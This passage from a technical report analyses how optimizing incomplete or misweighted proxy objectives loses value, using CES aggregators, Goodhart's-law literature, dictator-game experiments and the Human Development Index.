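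Somebody must tell the robot what to leave alone, but the omitted objectives are often ones that nobody listed or could measure. A robot that holds everything else constant would also have to undo welcome changes that happen on their own, and it would keep any objective that starts at a poor level there.

The other remedy is for the human to check the state at regular intervals and either supply a new proxy or switch the robot off. Checking guarantees nothing by itself, because in the worst case the robot destroys a great deal of an omitted objective for a tiny gain on a counted one, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers omitted objectives only when it must do so to raise counted ones. They also define an objective's *sensitivity* as its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost, or roughly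 how much good it would do to devote slightly more resources to it.

If the proxy counts the objectives with the highest sensitivities, an efficient robot improves true utility as long as it doesn't move too far before the next check. On the website, the scarcest objectives have the highest sensitivity, so revenue and engagement are the right ones to count at the start. When all four levels reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the human has to stop the robot. With other numbers, the guarantee can end before the optimum, because it holds only while every counted objective is more sensitive than every omitted one.

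Combining the remedies closes this gap. The human lets the robot trade only the most sensitive objective against the least sensitive one, freezes the rest, and then picks a new pair. If U is concave and C is convex, this process converges to the true optimum, where all the sensitivities are equal. This is the same condition as in the last section, that exchange rates match relative prices.

Neth (2026) objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the human needs to measure every objective, and its effect on true utility, to know which sensitivities are highest. Anyone who could do that would have little reason to use a proxy. Neth suggests a weaker rule of optimizing the best available proxy and stopping when things start to get worse. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to judge, because the damage may appear late or have some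 other cause, such as a natural disaster.

### Neth's two balance conditions

Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If utility never falls below some level u, then the set of feasible states with utility of at least u includes every feasible state. Once the floors are ignored, this set extends downwards without limit, so it isn't compact. But an incomplete proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

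The condition is also too weak because the theorem guarantees damage only if some floor is low enough. Neth illustrates this with two objectives, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, both floors are at zero, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The proxy counts only happiness. The table lists the important points and adds the resources used at each, 2^x for happiness and 2^y for beauty.

| State | x, y | True utility | Resources used | Product of resources |
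|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 3.32, 3.32 | 6.64 | 10, 10 | 100 |
| Better start | 3, 3 | 6 | 8, 8 | 64 |
| Proxy optimum | 4.25, 0 | 4.25 | 19, 1 | 19 |
| Worse start | 2, 2 | 4 | 4, 4 | 16 |

Optimizing the proxy lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3) but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the starting point is (2, 2), even though the compactness condition holds in both cases. The lower limit on beauty prevents a worse result. If that limit were −100, true utility would end near −96, because happiness could still never exceed 4.32.

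Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some omitted objective is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted objective is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state where that objective is at its floor is worse than the start.

The robot ends with all omitted objectives at their floors. It therefore misses the true optimum if Minimal Balance holds, and ends up with lower utility than it started with if Actual Balance holds. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for both starts and Actual Balance holds only for (3, 3). Neither condition depends on how low utility can go. They also require less of the utility function, since Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states and Minimal Balance requires only the set of best states.

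Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so eliminating something valuable would probably make it worse. This is plausible for some omitted objectives but not others, and the elasticity of substitution helps tell them apart.

The last two columns of the table show how. The two objectives share a linear budget of 20 when measured by the resources they use. Because x + y is the base-2 logarithm of the product of the two amounts, true utility ranks states the same way as a Cobb-Douglas function, which has σ = 1. The robot improves on (2, 2) only because it has to leave 1 unit of resources for beauty. If that minimum were zero, the product at the proxy's optimum would be zero, which is worse than either start.

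This generalizes to any CES aggregator with σ of 1 or less and floors at zero. At an interior start every objective is above zero, so the score is too. Every objective is essential, so the score is zero whenever an omitted objective is at zero. Actual Balance therefore holds from every interior start, whatever the weights, budget and shape of the frontier.

### The price of an omission

When σ is above 1, an omission doesn't take the score to zero, and standard CES theory gives the exact loss. Take a linear budget B and prices pᵢ, as in the last section. Substituting the demand formula into the aggregator gives the highest possible score:

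U = B · (Σⱼ aⱼ^σ pⱼ^(1−σ))^(1/(σ−1))

An objective's share of spending at this optimum is its own term in the sum divided by the whole sum. Call that share s. If the objective falls to zero and the optimizer spends the money as well as it can on the others, the term disappears and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of what it was. So

fraction of value kept = (1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)) for σ above 1, and nothing for σ of 1 or less

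The table uses an objective that should receive 10% of spending. The last two columns show what happens if the objective falls to a millionth or a hundredth of its proper level instead of to zero.

| σ | Value kept if it falls to zero | If a millionth survives | If a hundredth survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 81% | 87% |
| 1.1 | 35% | 49% | 75% |
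| 1 | 0 | 28% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.001% | 9% |

At σ = 2, the fraction of value lost equals the share of spending the objective should have received. The loss is smaller than that share when σ is above 2 and larger when σ is below 2, rising very quickly as σ approaches 1. The last two columns show that the sharp threshold at σ = 1 applies only when an objective disappears completely. Under Cobb-Douglas, keeping the objective at a hundredth of its proper level preserves more than two thirds of the value, while at σ = 0.5 the same level preserves less than a tenth.

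Economists use the same formula in reverse to value new products. Nobody can observe a product's price before it exists, but *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices* (Feenstra, 1994) showed how to include new varieties in a CES index of import prices. *Measuring the Gains from Trade under Monopolistic Competition* (Feenstra, 2009) restates the correction as the change in the share of spending that goes to products available in both periods, raised to the power 1/(σ − 1). If a new product takes 10% of spending and nothing else changes, the cost of living falls to 0.9^(1/(σ−1)) of its former level. Feenstra notes that for σ between 0 and 1, the gain from a new good would be infinite.

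Feenstra also gives a version for a curved frontier and perfect substitutes, which fits the website example. In that version, the fraction of value kept is the square root of 1 − s. Diversity and well-being together deserve half the attention, so s is 0.5, and leaving them out keeps 71% of the value, or 14.1 out of 20.

About eight cents of each dollar spent in the United States goes to imports, according to *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018). In the simplest trade model that Feenstra discusses, losing all those imports would reduce Americans' real income by 2% if σ is 5, by 8% if σ is 2, and by 15% if σ is 1.5. The share of spending is easy to observe, but it is of little use for predicting the loss without an estimate of σ.

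The formula also assumes that σ, which people estimate from choices between ordinary quantities, stays the same down to zero, where there are usually no choices to observe. Under CES, the price people would pay for a little more of a good rises without limit as its quantity approaches zero. *Estimating the Benefits and Costs of New and Disappearing Products* warns that the CES method may therefore overstate the benefits of greater product availability, in which case it would also overstate the loss from omitting an objective. The formula could instead understate that loss if the last few units of something are harder to replace than the ones people normally trade, as with water.

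With these cautions, the formula shows when Neth's conditions hold for σ above 1. On a linear frontier, every objective has a positive level at the optimum for any finite σ, so Minimal Balance always holds. Actual Balance holds if, for some omitted objective, the starting score is more than (1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)) times the best possible score. With σ = 2 and a deserved share of 10%, the omission is certain to make the world worse only if the world starts above 90% of its potential, and a world that starts far below its potential can gain a lot from an optimizer that ignores something valuable.

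Greater skill at the counted objectives strengthens this effect. In the last section, the agency had equal weights, σ = 2 and a budget of 100, and a new well cut the price of water to a hundredth of its earlier level. Before the well, the best plan spent half the budget on food, and leaving food out would have cut the best score from 50 to 25. After the well, the best plan spent only 1% of the budget on food, and leaving it out would have cut the best score from 2,525 to 2,500. At σ = 0.5, the well would have increased the share of the budget that the best plan spent on food, and the score without food would have been zero both before and after.

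Neth defines the *ideal proxy loss* as the best possible true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's optimum. This is the most utility worth giving up to find and optimize the true function instead. The formula gives this limit for a single omitted objective. An agency with σ = 2 should give up at most 10% of its best possible utility to start counting an objective that should receive 10% of spending, while an agency with σ = 1 should be willing to give up almost all of its utility if the objective would otherwise vanish.

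### Is human value fragile?

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing of worth. The essay imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which replays one highly optimized experience until the end of time. Yudkowsky concludes that there are several dimensions of value for which "a single blow and all value shatters". The argument holds only if human values have so many parts that someone writing them down will probably miss one, a powerful optimizer will drive the missing part to its minimum, and losing that part ruins everything else.

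The Alignment Forum's entry *Complexity of value* separates the claim that human values can't be compressed into a few simple rules from the claim that losing a small part of them would be disastrous. It illustrates the second claim with a phone number, since dialing nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to a friend. But every digit of a phone number is essential, whereas someone who buys nine of the ten items on a shopping list usually has most of what they wanted.

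Complexity can make value more or less fragile, depending on σ. Suppose that value has 100 equally important parts, and that a designer has a 99% chance of including each one. If σ is 2, the designer can expect to keep 99% of the value. With 1,000 parts, the designer will probably omit more of them, but each omission matters less, so the expected share is still 99%. If σ is 1 or less and omitted parts fall to zero, the designer keeps all of the value only by including every part, and otherwise keeps none. The chance of including every part is 37% with 100 parts and 0.004% with 1,000.

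Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue from complexity in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove a lower bound on how much information a designer must supply about the true reward for a very capable agent with a fixed objective to do better than a chosen safety threshold. They suggest that, for an AI agent that maintains a company's software, this could reach millions or billions of terabytes. Their rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the argument avoids Neth's objection about utilities that are bounded below.

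However, their bound is large only in settings where a world optimized for an unrelated goal is close to worthless, which is much of what the fragility argument set out to show. They also assume that the rewards of different outcomes, or of different clusters of similar outcomes, are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about another. By contrast, a designer who knows that value takes the CES form needs to convey only a list of objectives, their weights and σ, although describing each objective may take a lot of information. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information about the true reward improves on the starting point if the agent optimizes it gently enough.

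Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem gives good support to the claim that an optimizer will minimize whatever its objective leaves out, except for things that are useful as means. Yudkowsky allows for this exception when he discusses boredom. He argues that most optimizers would explore for a while because exploration helps them find better options, and would then spend nearly all their time repeating the best one they had found. Some novelty would survive, like the farm's soil, but only as much as the other goals require. By the table above, this small amount of novelty could preserve a good deal of value if σ is near 1, but very little if σ is well below 1.

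That leaves the claim that some single losses ruin everything, and here Yudkowsky relies on thought experiments. One mind has the feeling of making discoveries and finding love without any real discoveries or lovers. Another makes real discoveries, but has no experiences with which to enjoy them. Both futures seem nearly empty to Yudkowsky, and if that is right, experience and its connection to reality are each close to essential. A reader who thinks that a long and happy illusion is worth half as much as the real thing has a σ above 1 for this pair, and for that reader the argument fails at this step. (Boredom is a less clear case, because it is more a rule for combining experiences than a quantity of something, so leaving it out is closer to using the wrong aggregator.)

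Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* says that only some losses of human value would be fatal. *In Praise of Boredom* names three essential qualities, sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and says that losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value. It adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these three. In this report's terms, this is a nested aggregator, with a low σ between a few broad objectives and a higher σ among the many things inside each of them. The parts that a designer must not miss are then a small fraction of the total. The task is still hard if consciousness or sympathy is difficult to specify, but complexity elsewhere matters much less.

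The conclusion also depends on whether the outcome is compared with the best possible future or with today. At σ = 1.1, leaving out an objective that deserves 10% of spending loses 65% of the best possible score. If the optimizer can raise the best possible score to a thousand times today's, the result is still about 350 times today's score. "Almost nothing of worth" follows only if σ is at or below 1, or so close to 1 that the fraction kept is tiny.

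Whether one optimizer controls everything may also matter. With three objectives of equal weight and price under Cobb-Douglas, a single optimizer that omits the first objective brings the score to zero. If two optimizers each control half the budget, and one omits the first objective while the other omits the second, they spend a quarter of the total budget on each of these two objectives and half on the third. The score is then 94% of the best possible. This result requires that the levels of each objective add up across the two halves. If a life is worth living only when all three are present in the same life, both halves are worthless. Two optimizers that omit the same objective also do no better than one.

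## When the optimizer's aggregator is not the true one

Suppose the relief agency now counts both water and food but combines them by the wrong rule. In the earlier example, a new well makes water 100 times cheaper than food. The agency then buys 10,000 days of water and no food if it maximizes the weighted sum, 5,000 days of water and 50 of food if it maximizes Cobb-Douglas, and 99 days of each if it maximizes the minimum. The table gives each plan's true value as a share of the best attainable.

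| Agency maximizes | Truth is a weighted sum | Truth is Cobb-Douglas | Truth is the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 50.5% | 100% | 50.5% |
| Minimum | 2% | 19.8% | 100% |

Before the well, the agency held 50 days of each. If it wrongly maximizes the sum, the camp ends up with no food and the agency is worse off than when it started. If it wrongly maximizes the minimum, it nearly doubles both stocks but misses much larger gains. Wrongly maximizing a sum can therefore destroy what matters, not just forgo gains as wrongly maximizing a minimum does.

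Cobb-Douglas is a hedge between the two. With equal weights, it spends half the budget on each objective, so no other plan on the same budget can buy more than twice as much of either. Doubling both objectives doubles the score under any CES aggregator, so no other plan can score more than twice as high. On a linear budget, the agency therefore gets at least half the attainable value, whatever the true σ and weights. With n objectives, the guaranteed share falls to 1/n. If one of ten objectives is 100 times cheaper than the rest and the true aggregator is a sum, equally weighted Cobb-Douglas gets only 10.9% of the attainable value.

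The other figures depend more on the example. If the well had only halved the price of water, maximizing the minimum would have achieved 67% of the attainable value when the true aggregator was a sum and 94% when it was Cobb-Douglas. The zeros in the top row also depend on food being able to fall to zero. If the agency had to buy at least one day of food, maximizing the sum would achieve 19.9% of the attainable value when the true aggregator was Cobb-Douglas, slightly more than maximizing the minimum does, and 1% when it was the minimum.

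*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls Goodhart's law "strong" if pushing a proxy to its limit drives the goal to its minimum, and "weak" if the goal merely stays below its maximum. The paper treats the proxy as the goal plus an error. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the proxy. In another example, the error has frequent extreme values and tends to be large when the goal is small, and the goal falls towards zero as the proxy rises.

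A wrong aggregator can produce a similar link between error and goal. If the optimizer uses the average of two levels when the true aggregator is their geometric mean, it overestimates the value by ½(√x₁ − √x₂)², which is zero when the levels are equal. In the camp, this error is largest for the plan with no food, which also has the highest sum.

### Why the wrong aggregator looks right

Start from one unit of each objective and shift 0.05 from one to the other. The weighted sum loses nothing and Cobb-Douglas loses 0.00125. If the shift is 0.95 instead, the sum still scores 1, Cobb-Douglas scores 0.31 and the minimum scores 0.05. For a small shift d, a CES aggregator with equal weights loses about d²/(2σ), so the loss that would reveal σ shrinks with the square of the shift. (The minimum is easier to detect from a balanced start, because it loses the full 0.05.)

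Suppose someone judges the score with a random error of 0.01 each time. With a shift of 0.05, they would need about 256 independent judgements to distinguish Cobb-Douglas from a sum by two standard errors. With a shift of 0.5, the Cobb-Douglas score falls by 0.13, so one judgement is enough. Even careful answers therefore give very little information about σ if people judge only small departures from the status quo.

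Economists met the same difficulty with production data. Kmenta (1967), in *On Estimation of the CES Production Function*, approximated the logarithm of CES by the logarithm of Cobb-Douglas plus a correction. In this report's notation, with weights that sum to 1,

ln U ≈ a₁ ln x₁ + a₂ ln x₂ + (ρ/2) · a₁a₂ · (ln(x₁/x₂))²

Only the last term depends on ρ, and it is zero when the two levels are equal. Kmenta fitted the formula to data on capital and labour in the US non-farm economy from 1947 to 1960 and estimated σ at 0.67, which was not significantly different from 1. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.43 to 1.6, which is too wide to tell whether both inputs are essential or neither is.

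More varied comparisons help identify the true aggregator. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study how to infer the exponent of a power mean from a policy maker's choices between outcomes for a group of people. They prove that if the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the group's size. But this guarantee covers only predictions of further comparisons of the same kind as those in the data, and a strong optimizer may produce outcomes unlike any in the data.

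Pardeshi and colleagues also ran simulations with estimated utilities for 18 people involved in a food donation service. Their method recovered the exponent from noisy comparisons less consistently when the true value was −1.62 (σ = 0.38) than when it was +1.62. They suggest that changing a negative exponent affects the model's fit less than changing a positive one. If so, σ is hardest to estimate in the range where every objective is essential.

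Tests on random alternatives can be misleading too. Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, scored 1,000 random alternatives with nine attributes each. A simple sum had a correlation of 0.99 with a rule that also included the product of every pair of attributes, but only 0.48 with a rule that included the product of all nine. In simulations reported in *Simplified approaches for multicriteria decision making under uncertainty* (1995), adding up a utility for each attribute barely changed the order of preference, and the shape of each utility mattered far more than the form of aggregation. This offers limited reassurance about weighted sums, because adding logarithms gives Cobb-Douglas, so a mistake about the shape can be a mistake about σ.

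Even when two measures are highly correlated, the option that scores highest on one can score badly on the other. If two levels are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, their sum has a correlation of 0.95 with their geometric mean and 0.87 with their minimum. Yet in the camp example, the plan with the highest sum is worthless by either measure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a related example for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI model on a reward estimated from people's preferences. In that example, the reward appears predictive in training, but optimizing it lowers the share of answers that people would truly accept.

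Modellers sometimes choose an aggregator's form by convention. Economists normally used a multiplicative formula for the harm from warming, but Weitzman (2010), in *What Is the "Damages Function" for Global Warming*, found little explanation in the climate literature for why they had chosen one formula over another.

### Wrong weights

An optimizer can also have the right aggregator with the wrong weights. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) call this "misweighting" in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They tested four cases by training agents in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and a video game. In one case, where the proxy penalized lane changes too lightly, the true reward dropped suddenly as model size increased. It did not drop with model size in the other three, although in the video game, longer training on a misweighted proxy eventually reduced the true reward.

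We would expect sudden changes from a weighted sum on a linear budget. A wrong weight has no effect until it changes which objective has the highest weighted return per unit of budget, and then the optimizer moves its whole budget to that objective. If the ratio between any two weights is wrong by at most a factor of 2, the resulting allocation is still worth at least half as much as the best one.

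For Cobb-Douglas there is an exact formula for the loss. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize, derived it in a model of an agent that shops for a household. The household's true utility is the sum of aᵢ ln xᵢ, the logarithm of a Cobb-Douglas aggregator, and we can scale the weights to sum to 1. The best plan spends a share aᵢ of the budget on good i. An agent with estimated weights âᵢ, also scaled to sum to 1, spends âᵢ instead. Prices and the budget cancel when we subtract one utility from the other, leaving

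loss = Σᵢ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/âᵢ)

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and estimated weights, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Because utility here is the logarithm of the Cobb-Douglas score, the household keeps a fraction e^(−loss) of the best attainable score. The table shows the results for three goods with true weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Estimated weights | Loss | Share of the best score kept |
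|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.27 | 76% |
| 0.6, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.43 | 65% |
| 0.6, 0.3999, 0.0001 | 1.34 | 26% |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | infinite | 0% |

Swapping the weights of the most and least important goods reduces the value by about a quarter. Setting the third weight 20 times too low reduces the value by about a third, and setting it 2,000 times too low reduces the value by about three quarters. Only a weight of zero, which amounts to leaving the good out, reduces the value to zero.

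When small errors in the weights are the same and the optimal spending shares are too, the fraction lost under another CES aggregator is about σ times the fraction lost under Cobb-Douglas. Accurate weights therefore matter more when objectives are good substitutes, because spending responds more to the weights. When objectives are poor substitutes, mistaking the aggregator for a sum is more dangerous than getting the weights wrong.

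SatisfIA also simulated the model with random true weights and random errors. Here ε is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio of estimated to true weight. At ε = 1 a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of nearly 3, and at ε = 3 by a factor of about 20. The simulation generated random budget allocations, ranked them by estimated utility, and computed the average true utility at each rank.

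At ε = 1, true utility rose right up to the top-ranked plan, so there was no Goodhart effect. The agent didn't reach the true optimum, but picking the plan with the highest estimate was still the best way to use the ranking. At ε = 3, true utility rose until about the 950th of 1,000 plans and then fell sharply. Always choosing the plan at the 95th percentile would have worked better than always choosing the top one. The Goodhart effect was stronger with fewer goods and with true weights that were closer to equal.

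These simulated agents take their estimates at face value, even though the estimates are often wrong by a factor of 20. Expected utility in this model depends only on the expected value of each weight, so an agent that knew how large the errors usually were could correct for them. If the logarithms of the true weights have a standard deviation of 1 and ε is 3, the correction raises the ratio between any two estimates to the power 1/10. A thousandfold difference between two estimates then becomes a twofold difference in spending. The project expects that an agent with accurate beliefs about the spread of the true weights and the spread of the errors would show no Goodhart effect.

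In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that getting a variable's numbers wrong usually matters less than putting it in the wrong category. The essay treats some variables as tradable, with roughly linear value, and others as necessary. An optimizer that treats a necessary variable as tradable may give it up for gains elsewhere. One that treats a tradable variable as necessary may sacrifice an enormous amount of other goods to keep it above zero. If each variable is in the right category, wrong numbers only rescale parts of the utility function. The three-good example supports Armstrong's claim for modest errors, but a weight that is 2,000 times too low does more damage than some of the wrong aggregators in the first table.

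### When an extreme choice is the right one

A corner solution is not by itself evidence of a mistake. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One reward function gives it 1 point for each turn on the left square, and another does the same for the right square. The robot can't learn which is correct, but assigns a probability of 50.1% to the first and 49.9% to the second. Its best policy is to go to the left square and stay there forever.

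Suppose a supporter of the right square had to choose the robot's policy before knowing which function would get the higher probability, with both equally likely to. Staying on the likelier square would give the supporter an even chance of a full reward. Alternating between the squares would guarantee at most half the reward, minus what is lost on the turns the robot wastes moving. With linear returns, the supporter should prefer staying on the likelier square, even though this looks like a bad case of Goodhart's law when a difference of 0.2 percentage points makes the robot ignore the right square completely.

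Armstrong concludes that people fear such policies because they know things about their values that the example leaves out, including diminishing returns. Suppose the robot could divide a budget between the two squares without having to travel. With linear returns, it would spend everything on the left square. With diminishing returns, the tiny difference in probability would make the split only slightly uneven. The robot would spend 50.2% on the left if the value of each square grew with the square root of spending, and 50.1% if it grew with the logarithm.

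Armstrong also expects that if two small changes cancel out in value, making both a million times larger will typically leave the world much worse. This matches the Cobb-Douglas results when starting from one unit of each objective, where shifting 0.05 from one objective to the other barely lowers the score and shifting 0.95 removes most of it. An agent that learns from small trades and assumes linear returns will therefore overestimate how good the extremes are.

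Diminishing returns do little to protect the less likely objective if they diminish too slowly. In Armstrong's example, the next turn on a square where the robot has already spent n turns is worth 1/(ln n + 1). If future rewards are discounted and both reward functions have some probability of being correct, the best policy returns to both squares infinitely often, but its visits to one of them can be very rare. If the probabilities are 90% and 10% and we ignore travel time, the robot will have spent about 3 trillion turns on the left square by the time it has spent 10 on the right, because returns that diminish this slowly are almost linear.

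In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objects to relying on a mixture of possible utility functions at all. He points out that a function's weight in the mixture sets the rate at which the optimizer trades it off, but doesn't reserve any resources for it. Unless the true function has more than half the weight, the optimizer might drive it to its lowest value to increase the others. Armstrong replied that this worst case assumes the true function is roughly linear in resources. With logarithmic returns, a candidate with a probability of 1% would get 1% of the budget. With square-root returns, it would get only 0.01% against a single rival. The reply is convincing only if returns diminish quickly enough and the mixture includes the true function or something close to it.

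*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), also by Armstrong, shows how the aggregator changes what an uncertain agent neglects. The agent knows that humans value 5 particular variables and 100 of another 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. Some of the uncertain variables are "stiff", which means they need 40 times as much investment to reach a given level. If the agent maximizes the expected average of the variables that matter, it raises each stiff variable to only a fortieth of the level of the other uncertain ones. If it maximizes their expected minimum, it still invests little in the stiff variables when there are few of them, betting that none matters. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that at least one matters is above 98%, and the agent essentially treats all 1,005 variables as necessary.

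An agent that is unsure which aggregator is the true one also has to put the candidates on a common scale, and this normalization is one of Armstrong's conditions for not fearing Goodhart effects unduly. Suppose the agency thinks the three aggregators in the first table are equally likely to be true. If it maximizes the average of their raw scores, it buys only about 1 day of food, because the sum can reach 5,000 while the minimum can't exceed 99. If it first divides each score by the best attainable under that aggregator, it buys about 50 days of food, which is almost exactly the Cobb-Douglas plan. Averaged over the three aggregators, this plan gets 67% of the attainable value, compared with 41% from maximizing the minimum and 33% from maximizing the sum.

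## How substitutable are the things people value?

The agency in the last section had to hedge because it didn't know the true aggregator. There is some evidence about people's aggregators, but the elasticity can differ depending on whether the trade is between people, between parts of one person's welfare, or between kinds of value. For example, someone may hold that no amount of food makes up for a lack of water, and also that a large gain to one person makes up for a small loss to another.

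### Dividing money with a stranger

In the dictator game, one person divides money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. If every dollar given up brings the stranger one dollar, an even split is almost no evidence about σ, because it is an optimum under the equally weighted sum, Cobb-Douglas and the minimum. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, therefore varied the price of giving. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens under 8 different budgets (11 in the last session). In one, the student had 40 tokens worth 3 points each if kept and 1 point each if passed on. In another, the values were reversed. A point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision from each student.

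The design resembles the camp's change in the price of water, with the two people's payoffs as the objectives. When a passed token is worth three times a kept one, a student who maximizes the sum of the payoffs passes all 40 tokens. A student who maximizes the minimum passes 10, so that both people get 30 points, and one who maximizes an equally weighted Cobb-Douglas function passes 20. When a kept token is worth three times a passed one, the three students pass 0, 30 and 20 tokens, respectively.

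About 43% of the students followed one of three simple rules exactly. Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest rule.

| Rule | Exact fit | Exact or nearest fit |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| Minimum | 14.2% | 30.4% |
| Sum | 6.2% | 22.4% |

Andreoni and Miller then fitted a CES function to the inexact students in each group. The next table gives the elasticities, without the minus sign they use, and the share of tokens that each fitted function implies the student would pass on.

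| Nearest rule | σ | Giving costs 3 per point | Giving costs 1 | Giving costs ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 2.6 | 1% | 5% | 23% |
| Minimum | 0.74 | 45% | 38% | 32% |
| Sum | 3.0 | 4% | 28% | 78% |

Students near the minimum passed fewer tokens as giving became cheaper, just as the agency spends less on water after the new well when σ is below 1. The other two groups passed more.

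This assumes that the students had stable preferences to measure. Of the 176 students, 18 contradicted themselves, only 3 of them seriously, compared with 78% of simulated students who chose at random on eight budgets. But a CES aggregator doesn't fit everybody. In a further test with 34 students, 8 at least sometimes chose to reduce both their own payoff and the stranger's, mostly when the stranger was due to get more than they were. A CES score with positive weights can't represent this jealousy, because it can't fall when one person gains and nobody loses.

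With only 8 to 11 choices per student, Andreoni and Miller had to pool people to estimate σ. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected 50 choices from each of 76 Berkeley undergraduates, who picked points on budget lines drawn on a screen. They set aside the students who were almost entirely selfish or too inconsistent, and estimated a separate CES function for each of the remaining 45:

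- 2 treated the payoffs as perfect substitutes
- 22 had a ρ between 0.1 and 0.9, or a σ between about 1.1 and 10
- 5 were close to Cobb-Douglas
- 14 had a moderately negative ρ, and so a σ below 1
- 2 were close to the minimum

Most of these students fall between the sum and the minimum. Including the pure types, 24 lean towards the sum and 16 towards the minimum, so concern for the total is more common. The pure types were much rarer than in the earlier experiment, probably in part because students in that experiment faced only eight budgets and so had fewer chances to depart from a simple rule.

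These games mix how much people care about a stranger with how they trade one person's gain against another's. The published version (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007) adds games with three people, where the chooser also has to divide money between two strangers. *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism* reports that these choices also ranged from maximizing the sum to maximizing the minimum, and that people who favoured equality between strangers tended to favour it between themselves and others. Preferences vary among people who aren't students, too. *The Distributional Preferences of Americans* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2014) studied a large and diverse sample and found about as many people who put equality first as people who put the total first. *Distributional preferences and political behavior* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2017) found that those who put equality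 first were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012.

Andreoni and Miller point out that the payoffs in their game are changes in what people consume, not totals. This is the main weakness of the evidence, because a stranger who receives nothing in the game still has everything they owned before it. Someone who maximizes the sum of two ten-dollar prizes may be much less willing to let one person go hungry so that another can gain more. As the last section explained, choices near the status quo also reveal little about σ. A designer of an AI system could borrow the method of varying prices and use the results as evidence that people disagree. But the results don't contain a single σ to copy, and an average would misdescribe most of the participants.

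### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, education and income per person into one score for each country. It first converts each of these into an index between 0 and 1. Until 2010 the score was the arithmetic mean of the three indices, and since then it has been their geometric mean, as Anand (2018) sets out in *Recasting Human Development Measures*.

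In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, explained why it moved away from an arithmetic mean. Rodríguez argued that a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than it did before. Under an arithmetic mean, a given improvement in the health index adds the same amount to the score however bad health has become.

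UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) work through the figures for Benin. Life expectancy is 60.8 years on a scale from 20 to 85, so the health index is 40.8/65 = 0.628. The education index is 0.396. Income is $3,806 per person, which gives an index of 0.550 on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $75,000. Then

- arithmetic mean: (0.628 + 0.396 + 0.550)/3 = 0.525
- geometric mean: (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

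The 2010 reform lowers Benin's score by only 0.010, because its three indices are not very far apart. The choice of mean matters more within the education index, which is still an arithmetic mean of the schooling that children can expect (0.578) and the schooling that adults have had (0.213). UNDP defends this on the grounds that many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get every child into school. A geometric mean here would lower Benin's education index to 0.351 and its overall score to 0.495, a drop twice as large as the reform's.

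Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, objected to how the new formula traded life expectancy against income. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income would keep a country's score the same if life expectancy fell by a year. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, it was $0.51 per person per year, less than 0.3% of average income. A policy that cut Zimbabwean life expectancy by a year and raised annual incomes by 52 cents would therefore have raised the country's score. In the richest countries, the amount was about $9,000.

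We can see where this comes from by differentiating the two formulas. With the current scales, the value of a year of life is

- arithmetic mean: 0.102 × income
- geometric mean: income × ln(income/100)/(life expectancy − 20)

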